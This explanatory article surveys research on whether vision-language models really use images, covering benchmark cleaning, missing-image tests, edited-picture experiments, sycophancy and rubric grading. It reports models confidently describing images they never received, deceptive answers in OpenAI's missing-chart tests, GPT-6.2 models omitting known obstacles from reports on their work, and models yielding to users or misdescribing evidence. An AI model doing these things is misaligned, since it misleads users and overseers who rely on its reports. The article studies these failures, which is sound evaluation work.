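On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro 468 and Gemini 3 Pro 335. Many of these were the same questions, so the three lists together came to 802. Removing them cut the benchmark from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%. The results for all three benchmarks were:

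| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean selects questions by the models' own results, so the 15.4% score does not establish GPT-5.1's true ability to interpret microscope images, or that the other 46 points were bluff. In the full test, GPT-5.1 gave about 641 right answers. B-Clean removed the questions behind about 604 of them, and would have done so whether or not GPT-5.1 had also read the image correctly.

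The selection can push a score below chance. A model that ignores pictures and always gives the same answer to the same question would score exactly zero on the cleaned test, because the cleaning removed every question it could get right. Random guessing would score about 20%, or 48 right answers, while GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, or 37. A likely reason is that the remaining questions are those whose wording led all three models to a wrong option. A model that can't make out the picture and relies on the wording will do worse on these questions than random guessing.

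Differences in difficulty between questions add to the problem. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and a model reads the picture correctly in 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. If the wording gives away the answers to all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, B-Clean keeps only the hard ones, and the model scores 20% even though its ability to read pictures hasn't changed.

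A cut of 77% does not mean that the wording gives away 77% of the answers, because models can also guess correctly. If three models guessed blindly and independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). Asadi and colleagues say that the heavy cuts do not necessarily mean the questions were poor, and that B-Clean scores can be used to compare only the models that took part in the cleaning.

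Even those comparisons are rather fragile. The researchers point out that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping second and third place on both. After cleaning, the gap between them was about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, which is too small to rank them reliably.

### When the picture is not needed but may still matter

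The MMMU-Pro row is good evidence that models do use images. All three models got between 67% and 73% right on four-option questions that none of them had answered from the text. Guessing can't produce scores that high, so most of the correct answers must have come from the pictures.

When a model answers correctly without an image, this is weaker evidence than it seems that the model ignores the image when it has one. Suppose a gardener writes that the oldest leaves of a tomato plant are yellow between the veins and attaches a photograph that shows it. A good model will suggest magnesium deficiency with or without the photograph. Removing the photograph shows that the description was enough, but when the model had both, it could have used either or both to reach the answer.

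The same point applies to the benchmark totals. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* takes the 70–80% to mean that the images contributed only the remaining 20–30% of performance. That remainder is a minimum, because the images may also have supported many of the answers that the text alone could have produced. Asadi and colleagues claim that the usual benchmark score can't distinguish a model that read the picture from one that answered without it. They say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images.

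Multiple-choice tests also miss part of how a picture helps a user. A model asked about the tomato plant might name magnesium with or without the photograph, but it would need the photograph to add correctly that the yellowing has reached the upper leaves. A test that records only the chosen option would not detect this difference.

### OpenAI's test with missing charts

OpenAI has run its own missing-image test and published the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For the test, it removes all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 9% of the replies from GPT-5's reasoning version were deceptive, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3.

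OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation. It removed something essential, such as an image, from user requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The drop from 87% to 9% suggests that such training can work, at least on requests similar to those used in training. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are underspecified or have no answer. GPT-5 declined to answer in 53% of the cases where it should have, and o3 in 44%.

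The 9% is also hard to reconcile with Phantom-0, where GPT-5 was among the models that gave confident descriptions in more than 60% of replies. The two tests use different questions and different criteria for classifying replies. Questions about missing charts may also have resembled OpenAI's training more closely than questions about missing plants or newspapers did.

Four months later the figures were much worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2, again in their reasoning versions. It divided the CharXiv test by how tightly the prompt restricted the form of the answer:

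| Prompt | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that some of the prompts contained demands such as "Only output an integer". A model can't follow that instruction and also report that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the format. This explains the difference between 88.8% and 54% well, but not the rise from 34.1% to 54% under lenient prompts, and OpenAI itself says that the format was only part of the cause. The same card shows that GPT-5.2 did no worse than GPT-5.1 when a web-browsing tool was broken, and that its estimated rate of deception in live traffic fell, so the worse results on missing images were not part of a general decline.

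These percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier 9%. The GPT-5 card gives one figure without dividing the prompts into strict and lenient, and a different mix of prompts could explain some of the change. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is sounder because both were given the same test.

A prompt that demands a short answer, such as "Reply with one word, iron or magnesium", leaves the model no room to report that the photograph never arrived. So does a program that expects a number for every receipt it sends. Allowing "no image received" as an answer removes the conflict, though the 54% shows that this alone would not have fixed GPT-5.2.

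### Later models

OpenAI has since moved its testing towards other failures. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) replaced the set of deception tests with estimates based on real conversations, and the card's safety evaluations do not include the charts test. The card does report a related weakness in a test made of health conversations, where GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and was worse at seeking information that might be missing.

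OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists no missing-image test either. OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour by having the new model reply to past ChatGPT conversations, but it excludes conversations that contain images or other media, where a lost photograph would show up. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the tests for deceptive interactions with users cover coding tasks and a broken search tool. The card's vision section covers whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images.

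OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, both include a test named "Blocker Deception". In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A missing photograph is a kind of obstacle, so the finding gives some grounds for concern, but it covers reports on completed work and can't replace a test with pictures.

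Between o3 and GPT-5.2, the published figures fell sharply and then rose sharply, so they offer little basis for predicting how a current model would behave. Asadi and colleagues provide an outside check on Google's and Anthropic's models, but they tested only versions from 2025. They also found that newer versions of a model sometimes had higher mirage rates than older ones, so a newer version can't be assumed to be better.

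### Comparing answers before replying

Asadi and colleagues propose turning the experiment into a safeguard. A supervising program would ask the model the user's question with and without the image, and perhaps also in different words. If the replies with and without the image were similar, the program would treat the answer as ungrounded and would not pass it on unchanged.

Comparing one reply given with the photograph to one given without it isn't enough, because replies can differ even when the model sees no picture. Gemini 3 Pro said the same missing newspaper was in Spanish in one setting and in Chinese in another. The program has to compare how often each answer comes up. In the previous section's leaf example, the question alone justifies a 40% chance of magnesium deficiency, and the clear photograph raises it to 86%. If the program collects 20 replies with the photograph and 20 without,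 a model that uses the photograph properly would answer "magnesium" about 17 times with it and 8 times without it. If the count is about 8 in both cases, the photograph is not influencing the diagnosis.

The right next step depends on why the counts match. The file may have been lost, or the model may have ignored it. The photograph may also be too blurred to favour either diagnosis, in which case the answers should not change and the user needs to send a better picture. In the tomato plant example, matching counts would be a false alarm, because the gardener's description already pointed to magnesium. A program that withheld every answer the image did not change would therefore block some good ones. The comparison also tests whether the answers depend on the photograph, not whether they are correct, so a model that misreads the photograph can still pass.

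There is some evidence that the approach works. Asadi and colleagues report that, in a companion study, a system of this type combined several models that interpret heart data. Individually, the models still produced mirages at rates comparable to those of the commercial models. The combined system's mirage rate fell to zero, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. However, the system also cross-checked different types of input against each other, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the comparison with and without images. The result also covers only one medical specialty.

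The extra runs take time and money, so companies may be reluctant to use them for everyday questions. Lost uploads are cheaper to catch, because ordinary software can check whether a file has arrived before it calls the model. Users can also try a rough version of the comparison by asking the same question in a new chat without the photograph. If the assistant again describes green veins on a yellow leaf, the first description is worth checking. If it asks for the photograph instead, that is a good sign about the app, but it doesn't show that the original answer used the picture.

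## Experiments in which the evidence contradicts what the model expects

A photograph of an ordinary dog can't show whether a model counted the legs or relied on the learned fact that dogs have four, because both methods give the same answer. If someone edits in a fifth leg, counting gives five and the learned fact gives four. Researchers call such edited pictures counterfactual images. They show whether a model's answer follows the picture or what it learned earlier when the two disagree, whereas missing-image tests show what it can answer without a picture.

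### One leg too many

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one feature in each of a set of familiar things. An image generator added a leg to 91 animals, so that birds had three and mammals five. Other pictures showed an Adidas logo with four stripes, flags with a star or stripe too many or too few, chessboards with one piece removed or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row. They also used optical illusions, some redrawn so that the well-known answer became false, and grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

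Five models from early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, made no mistakes on a set of unedited pictures. On the main test, their accuracy averaged 17.05% overall and 2.12% on the animal pictures. Yes-or-no questions about illusions raise the overall average slightly, since random guessing would score 50% on them. Without the illusions, the average is about 11%.

Over the whole test, 75.7% of all answers matched the familiar version (or, in the grids, the surrounding pattern), which accounts for about nine in ten of the wrong answers. On the grids alone, 56% of answers did. The models could not have memorised the grid patterns, because the researchers had just invented them, so a model can evidently take its expectation from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

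The extra legs were easy to see. In a separate experiment with 78 people, those who saw an animal for two seconds counted the legs correctly in 93.75% of the edited pictures, compared with 50% for those who saw it for a fifth of a second.

Vo and colleagues then removed the backgrounds, which cut the share of familiar answers by about 41 percentage points but raised accuracy by only 21, to 38%. In net terms, about half of the lost familiar answers became correct and the rest became other miscounts. Recognising the subject explains much of the failure, but these models were also poor at counting.

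### Newer models

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in more recent models. It used 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and one in which a feature appears an unusual number of times, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four possible counts. They averaged 91.6% correct on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of their errors on the altered pictures gave the usual number. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but this is the majority verdict of 25 people per picture, and one person would probably do worse.

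Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model from Google, scored 64.6% on the altered ones. A model's accuracy on typical photographs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on untypical ones.

When the edit removed a feature, such as one of four legs, the models wrongly gave the usual count 64–67% of the time, compared with 22–36% when the edit added a feature. If this carries over to photographs of machines or furniture, a model is more likely to overlook a missing screw than an extra one.

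Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, went beyond counting. Their pictures include objects with an expected part removed, altered logos and common objects with an unusual feature. They also include brain scans in which the tumour has the brightness pattern of a different type of scan. The results of the three tests were:

| Test | Models | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, altered pictures | Familiar answer, altered pictures |
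|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of 5, from 2025 | 100% | 17.05% | 75.7% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16, mostly newer | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% |

(The first row's figures for altered pictures also cover the unmodified illusions.)

GPT-5 scored 30.72% on the original test, against 20.25% for the best of the five earlier models. This is a better comparison than the rise from 17% to 49.5%, which shouldn't be read as progress because the pictures differ and blind guessing among four options already scores 25%. Much of GPT-5's gain on the original test came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, compared with 4.76% on animal legs.

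Sun and colleagues' prompts reminded the model of the familiar fact before asking about the picture, so their figures measure its performance under a deliberate distraction. None of the three tests covers the flagship models of late 2026.

### An expectation that comes from the picture

Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether the wording of the question, and so the language prior, caused these errors. They replaced names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal", and accuracy hardly changed. The models must have recognised the parrot in the picture and then recalled how many legs parrots have.

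An answer can depend heavily on the photograph and still contradict it. With no picture, "How many legs does this animal have?" could refer to a spider. A picture of a five-legged dog makes the model far more likely to answer "four", so a program that compares answers with and without the photograph would miss the error.

Wording can make things worse, though. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above the picture, accuracy fell by another 4.5 points.

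Users rarely photograph things like five-legged dogs, which is a fair objection to drawing practical conclusions from such pictures. If one photograph in fifty contained something that contradicts expectations, and the accuracy figures from *CounterCount* applied, overall accuracy would be 0.98 × 91.6% + 0.02 × 49.5%, or 90.8%, less than a percentage point below the figure for ordinary pictures. But people often ask about a photograph because something in it looks odd, so untypical cases may be much more common among the photographs they ask about than among photographs in general.

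### Warnings, zooming and longer thinking

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to look carefully. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 1.9 points when they told the model to answer only from what is visible, and by 2.7 points when they asked it to double-check its answer. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and that counts might be unrealistic, which added 4.3 points and brought the average to 53.8%. The warning and the instruction to count only what is visible also make it hard to argue that the models noticed the fifth leg but assumed that the user wanted to know about normal dogs.

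Reasoning before answering had a similarly small effect. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on for four open models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 3.8 points on average. They switched it off for their main results, so the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 may understate the accuracy a user gets from a product that reasons by default.

Image tools let a model crop or enlarge part of a picture. Vo and colleagues found that o4-mini's accuracy rose from 23.2% without tools to 25.1% in ChatGPT, where it could use them. It used them on only about 30% of the questions, but it scored 51.6% on those. They conclude that tools are highly effective when the model uses them. However, o4-mini chose when to use them, and it may have chosen questions on which it would have done better anyway. On the questions about animals, it scored only 8.3% even when it used them.

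Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the enlarged views themselves. The model received a crop or zoom centred on the altered feature, with no label or hint about the answer. For each model they report whichever of the two views helped more:

| Model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +11.8 (zoom) |
| GPT-5 | +4.5 (crop) |
| Six open models | from −5.7 to +0.5 |

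These gains are probably at the high end, because picking the better view afterwards favours the tools, and a model working alone would first have to find the right spot. Averaged over all eight models, the benefit also varied with the task. Crops helped with everyday objects, but enlarging made counting slightly worse. With the brain scans, zooming raised accuracy by 5.3 points but increased unclear or noncommittal answers by 5.2 points.

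A closer view may do little because the necessary information is often already in the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of one small model's vision encoder, and it distinguished five-legged from four-legged animals with 95% accuracy. The full model was right 50% of the time and almost always answered "four". The classifier may have detected traces of editing rather than the extra leg, since the five-legged pictures had gone through an additional editing step. A parallel test with four or five plain rectangles avoids that problem, and in it the classifier scored 99% and the full model 66%. Alzahrani and colleagues found further evidence by making open models give more weight to the part of the image that held the counted feature. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points without any new information.

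Training seems to help more than instructions. Molmo-72B, an open model trained to point at objects in pictures, counted the animals' legs correctly 90% of the time when it pointed at them first. But its accuracy on logos was about 9%, so pointing doesn't solve the problem for every kind of image.

### When the familiar answer is the right one

In all these tests, the correct answer is whatever the picture shows. Outside a test, a picture can mislead, and the model should then sometimes rely on background knowledge instead.

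How far a model should trust its expectation depends on how easily the particular photograph could be misleading. Suppose one dog in 100,000 has five legs, and a blurred photograph seems to show such a dog. Shadows, or a second dog standing behind the first, might create that impression in one blurred photograph of a normal dog in 1,000. False impressions are then a hundred times as common as real five-legged dogs, and "four" is almost certainly right. In a sharp photograph from the side, a normal dog might give that impression only once in ten million times, which would make five legs about a hundred times as likely as four. These numbers are invented, and they leave out edited photographs, which are surely more common than five-legged dogs.

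Whether a model should answer from the picture or from prior knowledge also depends on the question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses two kinds of question with *Visual-Counterfact*, a set of pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colours. For a blue strawberry, one question is what colour this strawberry is, and the other is what colour strawberries usually are. "Red" is the right answer only to the second.

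Many real questions are less clear. A user who photographs a leaf under a yellow lamp and asks whether it is turning yellow wants to know about the leaf itself. A good answer would keep the observation claim separate from the linking claim. It would say that the leaf looks yellow in the photograph, but that the whole picture has a yellow cast, so a photograph taken in daylight would be a better guide. The same approach works for the dog. Answering only "four" hides the conflict, while "The picture seems to show five legs, and one may belong to another dog" gives the user something to check.

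### Testing an explanation by editing what it cites

The tests so far assess answers, but edited pictures can also test whether an explanation is faithful. If a model's stated reason for identifying a sport is the ball, changing the ball should change the answer.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this idea in four steps:

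1. The model answers a question about a photograph. A follow-up message then asks it to explain the answer by its most important visual feature.
2. A second AI model extracts the feature that the explanation cites and writes an editing instruction.
3. An image editor alters that feature and should leave everything else as it was.
4. The first model answers and explains again, using the edited picture. A judge, also an AI model, gives two marks of 0 or 1. One records whether the new answer fits the edit, and the other whether the new explanation reflects it.

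The Counterfactual Consistency Score for a cited feature is the product of the two marks:

consistency score = answer fits the edit × explanation reflects the edit

An explanation that cites several features gets the average of their scores. In the experiments, each photograph had only one edit, so its explanation scored either 1 or 0.

In one example, a model dated a street scene to the 1950s and cited the cars. After the editor replaced them with cars from the 1990s, the model answered "1990s" and cited a silver sports car, for a score of 1. In another, the model identified rugby by the oval ball. The editor was told to replace the ball with a round football, but the model again answered "rugby" and cited an oval ball, for a score of 0.

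Ding and colleagues tested five models on 120 examples from OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs that require outside knowledge:

| Model | Answer fits the edit | Explanation reflects the edit | Both (consistency score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| InternVL3 14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
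| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |

Even the best model failed the test in about a third of cases. Based on the separate marks, Llama gave an answer that fitted the edit but an explanation that did not reflect it in about 16% of cases (0.599 − 0.435), compared with about 4% for Gemini. A Llama user would therefore more often have received a suitable new answer with an outdated reason.

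The ranking is less secure than it looks in the table. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model that extracts features and judges replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score dropped from 0.674 to 0.555, about the level of the best open models in the table. Changing the image editor made much less difference. The experiment can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is the better judge, as Ding and colleagues assume, or is lenient towards a model from its own family.

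### What an edit can get wrong

An image editor may leave artefacts, such as a smudge or an unnatural edge, or may change things it should have left alone. The model's answer could then change because the picture looks strange, not because the cited feature is gone. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest restricting edits to a marked area. A useful control is an equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as a parked car in the background of the rugby match. If that also changes the answer, the original change is weak evidence that the answer depended on the cited feature.

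The opposite fault is an edit that fails to change the picture as intended. The judge sees only the editing instruction and the model's replies, not the picture. If the editor had left the rugby ball oval, a model that correctly reported an oval ball would still have scored 0. Some replies that seem unfaithful may therefore be accurate descriptions of pictures that were not edited as planned.

A more basic difficulty is that an answer may still be reasonable after one cue is removed. Suppose the photograph also shows H-shaped goalposts and players in rugby shirts. "Rugby" would remain a sensible answer with a round ball on the tee, and the original explanation might have been true but incomplete. The score would still be 0. The second mark helps a little, because a model that keeps its answer but now cites the goalposts has at least responded to the edit, while one that still describes an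 oval ball is wrong about the image, whatever the other cues.

Editing the cues separately and together can get around this problem. If replacing the ball doesn't change the answer, and neither does removing the goalposts, but doing both changes it, then either cue was enough on its own. An explanation that cited only the ball was incomplete rather than false. The number of versions of the picture doubles with each cue, so two cues need four versions, including the original, and five cues need 32.

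Even a high score can show only that the answer depends on the feature named in the explanation, because Ding and colleagues ask for the explanation after the answer. This may be enough for a user who wants to know which part of the photograph to check.

### Questions that assume something false

In the tests with edited pictures, only the picture was unusual, but a user's question can also mislead a model. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a bicycle with nothing visibly wrong and asks, "What is broken here?" A model that names a bent spoke may have misread the wheel, or it may have detected that the spokes were straight and made up a fault because the user asked for one. Vo and colleagues criticise earlier tests for mixing these causes. Many of those tests put a misleading statement in the question, so a wrong answer could come from the wording or from the picture.

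Two cases in *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test built on false premises about images, show how the causes of error differ. In one, the question was about a magazine, but the picture showed a folded newspaper. In its written reasoning, the model first called the object "a newspaper or a large magazine", then located it without reconsidering whether it was a magazine. The picture was ambiguous, and the question led the model to treat the object as a magazine.

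In the other case, the model was asked for the position of a licence plate. It correctly noted in its reasoning that there was no licence plate, but gave a position anyway. The question left no obvious room for the right reply, much like the prompts about missing charts that required a bare number. A user can avoid part of the problem by asking "Is anything broken here, and if so, what?"

### Errors of seeing and errors of yielding

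Stating a belief, such as "I think the chain is broken," puts more pressure on a model to agree than asking a question does. Researchers call the tendency to put agreement with the user above accuracy sycophancy. To distinguish sycophancy from poor vision, a test has to establish the model's answer about the picture when the user hasn't stated a belief.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) does this by keeping the picture and the question fixed and changing only an accompanying sentence. It counts how often a model adopts a false sentence, and separately how often the adopted answer also contradicts the picture. Only the second counts as sycophancy. For the bicycle, the comparison might come out in any of these ways:

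| Neutral question | After "I think the chain is broken" | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| "The chain looks intact" | "The chain looks intact" | None |
| "The chain looks intact" | "Yes, the chain is broken" | Yielding |
| "The chain is broken" | "Yes, the chain is broken" | Seeing, or an expectation about bicycles |

The third row can also hide a model's tendency to yield to the user, since a model that already agrees with the user has no reason to change its answer. A test also needs repeated runs, as do comparisons that remove the image.

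*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looks for the same distinction in the model's written reasoning. One measure records whether the reasoning takes up the user's suggested answer, and another records whether the model describes the picture differently than it did without pressure. If the model writes "the chain looks intact, but the user is probably right", it has yielded openly. If it instead describes a gap in the chain, the user's belief has altered the reported evidence. This is worse for a reader, who will take the gap as independent confirmation of that belief. Neither measure shows for certain what the model detected, because written reasoning isn't always faithful.

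An experiment by Vo and colleagues offers some numbers, although they did not design it as a test of sycophancy. They showed models two labelled examples, an ordinary animal and a five-legged one, and then asked about a new altered animal. In one version they added a true hint that this animal had an unusual number of legs:

| Model | Usual count, no hint | Usual count, with hint | Correct, no hint | Correct, with hint |
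|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.9% | 13.0% | 2.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.5% | 30.4% | 23.8% | 60.8% |

With the hint, o4-mini stopped giving the usual number of legs, but almost 80% of its answers were wrong in some other way. It used the prompt's description of the animal but failed to count the legs. GPT-4.1 seems to have done much better. However, about three-quarters of the test animals had five legs, like the labelled example, so a model could score well by repeating "five".

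It is less clear how often models yield to users in everyday use. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that models yielded at consistently low rates on 100 ordinary photographs and at much higher rates on pictures of morally right or wrong behaviour. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will agree with anything a user says about a houseplant. Repeated pressure may matter more than a single remark. *Talked Out of the Truth* cites a study in which seventeen language models gave way more often as users persisted.

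The model is often right to accept the user's word, because the user can see things that the photograph leaves out. If a gardener sends a close-up of one yellow leaf and says it came from the bottom of the plant, the model should favour magnesium deficiency over iron deficiency. But if the gardener says the veins are yellow and the photograph clearly shows them green, the model should point out the difference and ask about it, since the gardener may have sent a picture of the wrong leaf.

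## Rubric and expert grading of answers about real images

Experiments with missing or edited pictures test whether an answer depends on the image. To judge whether an answer about an ordinary photograph is correct, graders first have to establish what the photograph shows. They often write the facts down as a list, called a rubric, and check each claim in the answer against it.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe how they built FACTS Multimodal, the image part of Google DeepMind's FACTS suite. They collected questions from various sources to reflect what users ask, and kept those with objective answers. The final set has 1,522 questions, 811 of them private so that developers can't tune their models to them. Some questions ask for a description, and others involve reading a chart, recognising an object or reasoning about a scene.

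For each question, human annotators listed the relevant facts. They marked a fact as essential if a satisfactory answer needs it, and as non-essential if it only adds context. An AI model then acts as an automated judge and makes two separate checks:

- Coverage: does the answer include the essential facts?
- No contradiction: is the answer free of claims that conflict with any fact in the rubric, with common knowledge or with the image?

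Only an answer that passes both checks counts as accurate.

An answer can omit non-essential facts without penalty, but it can fail if it gets one wrong. One question asked for an elaborate description of a mural of the letters A to I. A model's answer contained all four essential facts, including that the yellow H and I spell "hi". It still counted as inaccurate because it described the artist's signature, a non-essential detail, as white text inside the mural, when the name is in black text below it.

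### A rubric for the yellowing leaf

The following rubric is an invented example. A user uploads a photograph of a whole tomato plant and asks what is wrong with it. A specialist has examined the plant and found a magnesium deficiency.

Essential facts:

1. The leaves are yellow between veins that are still green.
2. The yellow leaves are the older ones at the bottom of the plant.
3. The plant is probably short of magnesium.

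Non-essential facts:

4. The newest leaves are green all over.
5. The plant is growing in a clay pot.

The assistant replies:

> The older leaves at the bottom are yellow between green veins, and the newest leaves are starting to yellow too. The plant is probably short of magnesium. The soil has a pH of 5.6.

| Claim in the answer | Essential facts covered | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Older leaves are yellow between green veins | 1 and 2 | None |
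| Newest leaves are starting to yellow | None | Conflicts with fact 4 |
| Plant is probably short of magnesium | 3 | None |
| Soil pH is 5.6 | None | None |

The answer covers every essential fact and still fails, because of what it claims about the newest leaves.

If the assistant dropped that claim, the answer would pass with the invented pH still in it. A pH of 5.6 is plausible for a plant that lacks magnesium, and nothing in the rubric or the photograph contradicts it. The check is for claims that the evidence contradicts, so it can miss claims that the evidence doesn't support. An annotator could add "the photograph does not show the soil's pH" to the rubric, but would have to guess in advance that a model would make one up.

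### Scores at launch and since

When Google DeepMind launched the suite in December 2025, no model passed both checks on even half of the questions. The published rates also show how the answers failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers, but only 46.9% passed both checks, so 20.8% were complete and contained a contradiction. The same kind of subtraction gives the rest of this table:

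| Model | Passed both checks | Complete, but with a contradiction | No contradiction, but incomplete | Failed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 15.8% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 22.9% | 11.9% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 32.1% | 6.3% | 35.9% |

More than half of Grok 4's complete answers contained a contradiction. GPT-5 contradicted the facts less often than the Gemini models but left out essential facts more often. The margins of error are about 3.5 points either way, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

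A long answer can fail even though nearly everything in it is true, so these scores don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. If an answer includes ten extra details, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Google DeepMind noted that scores on the image questions were generally the lowest of the suite's four parts. Some of the gap may come from the grading, since the answer to each of the suite's trivia questions is a single fact.

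Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, holds the private questions and runs the leaderboard. On 25 March 2026, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmarks, still listed Gemini 2.5 Pro first of 21 models on the image questions, with 46.86%. The next day, it reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the whole suite with an average of 67.71%. Both reports predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

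### How often the automated judge is wrong

Cheng and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of human graders, who marked each essential fact as supported or unsupported and looked for contradictions sentence by sentence. The comparison shows how often people agreed with each verdict:

| Judge's verdict | People agreed |
|---|---|
| Essential facts covered | 82.4% |
| Essential facts not covered | 64.6% |
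| No contradiction | 90.7% |
| Contradiction | 63.4% |

According to the human graders, more than a third of the contradictions that the judge reported were false alarms. The judge also missed 21.7% of the contradictions that the graders found.

Overall, the judge was stricter than the human graders. Its published error rates imply that people found contradictions in about 28% of the passages they checked, while the judge found them in about 35%. People considered the essential facts covered in about 56% of cases, and the judge did in about 44%. The launch scores may therefore be somewhat too low. It is less clear whether the judge treats all models equally, because its false alarms might be more common with some writing styles than others.

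An answer can pass for coverage and still omit some essential facts. In the validation, Cheng and colleagues set the pass mark at half of the essential facts. An answer about the tomato plant that mentioned the green veins and magnesium, but not which leaves were yellow, would have passed with two of the three facts.

Small changes to an AI judge's instructions can have large effects on its verdicts. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) gave two AI judges 8,386 pairs of answers about images and asked them whether the answer labelled as better fit the picture more closely. The judges rejected 568 pairs under the original instructions and 1,254 when the instructions included two worked examples. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so it isn't clear which set of instructions gave better results.

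A judge may also respond to the wording of the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a rubric's text can help predict the judge's verdict even when the answer is left out. This could happen if judges have learned that criteria phrased in certain ways are usually met. The study used text benchmarks and does not establish how the effect arises.

Developers can save money by having an AI model write the rubric as well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric grading, cites research in which rubrics written by one model were consistent with each other but differed greatly from those written by other models. Scores would then depend partly on which model wrote the rubric. FACTS avoids this problem by using human annotators.

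### Experts who check how a model read the image

An expert who reads the whole answer can notice a fault that is missing from the rubric. For example, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin et al., 2024) reported that GPT-4 with vision could choose the correct answer to a medical question while misreading the image in its explanation.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, looked for the same fault in newer products. They chose 32 real patient cases, 30 with X-rays or other scans, and submitted them to seven systems through their public interfaces, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5. The reference answers came from what happened to the patients, such as what surgeons found when they operated. An orthopaedic surgeon graded all 224 answers, and a panel of 19 physicians then reviewed every grade.

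Eleven of the cases were multiple-choice. To pass one, a system had to choose the right option and also interpret the image correctly. In one case, the researchers deliberately wrote a patient history that conflicted with the scan. All seven systems chose the right option, but three failed because they misread the image. Grading only the chosen option would have given a pass rate of 100%, compared with 57% under the physicians' grading.

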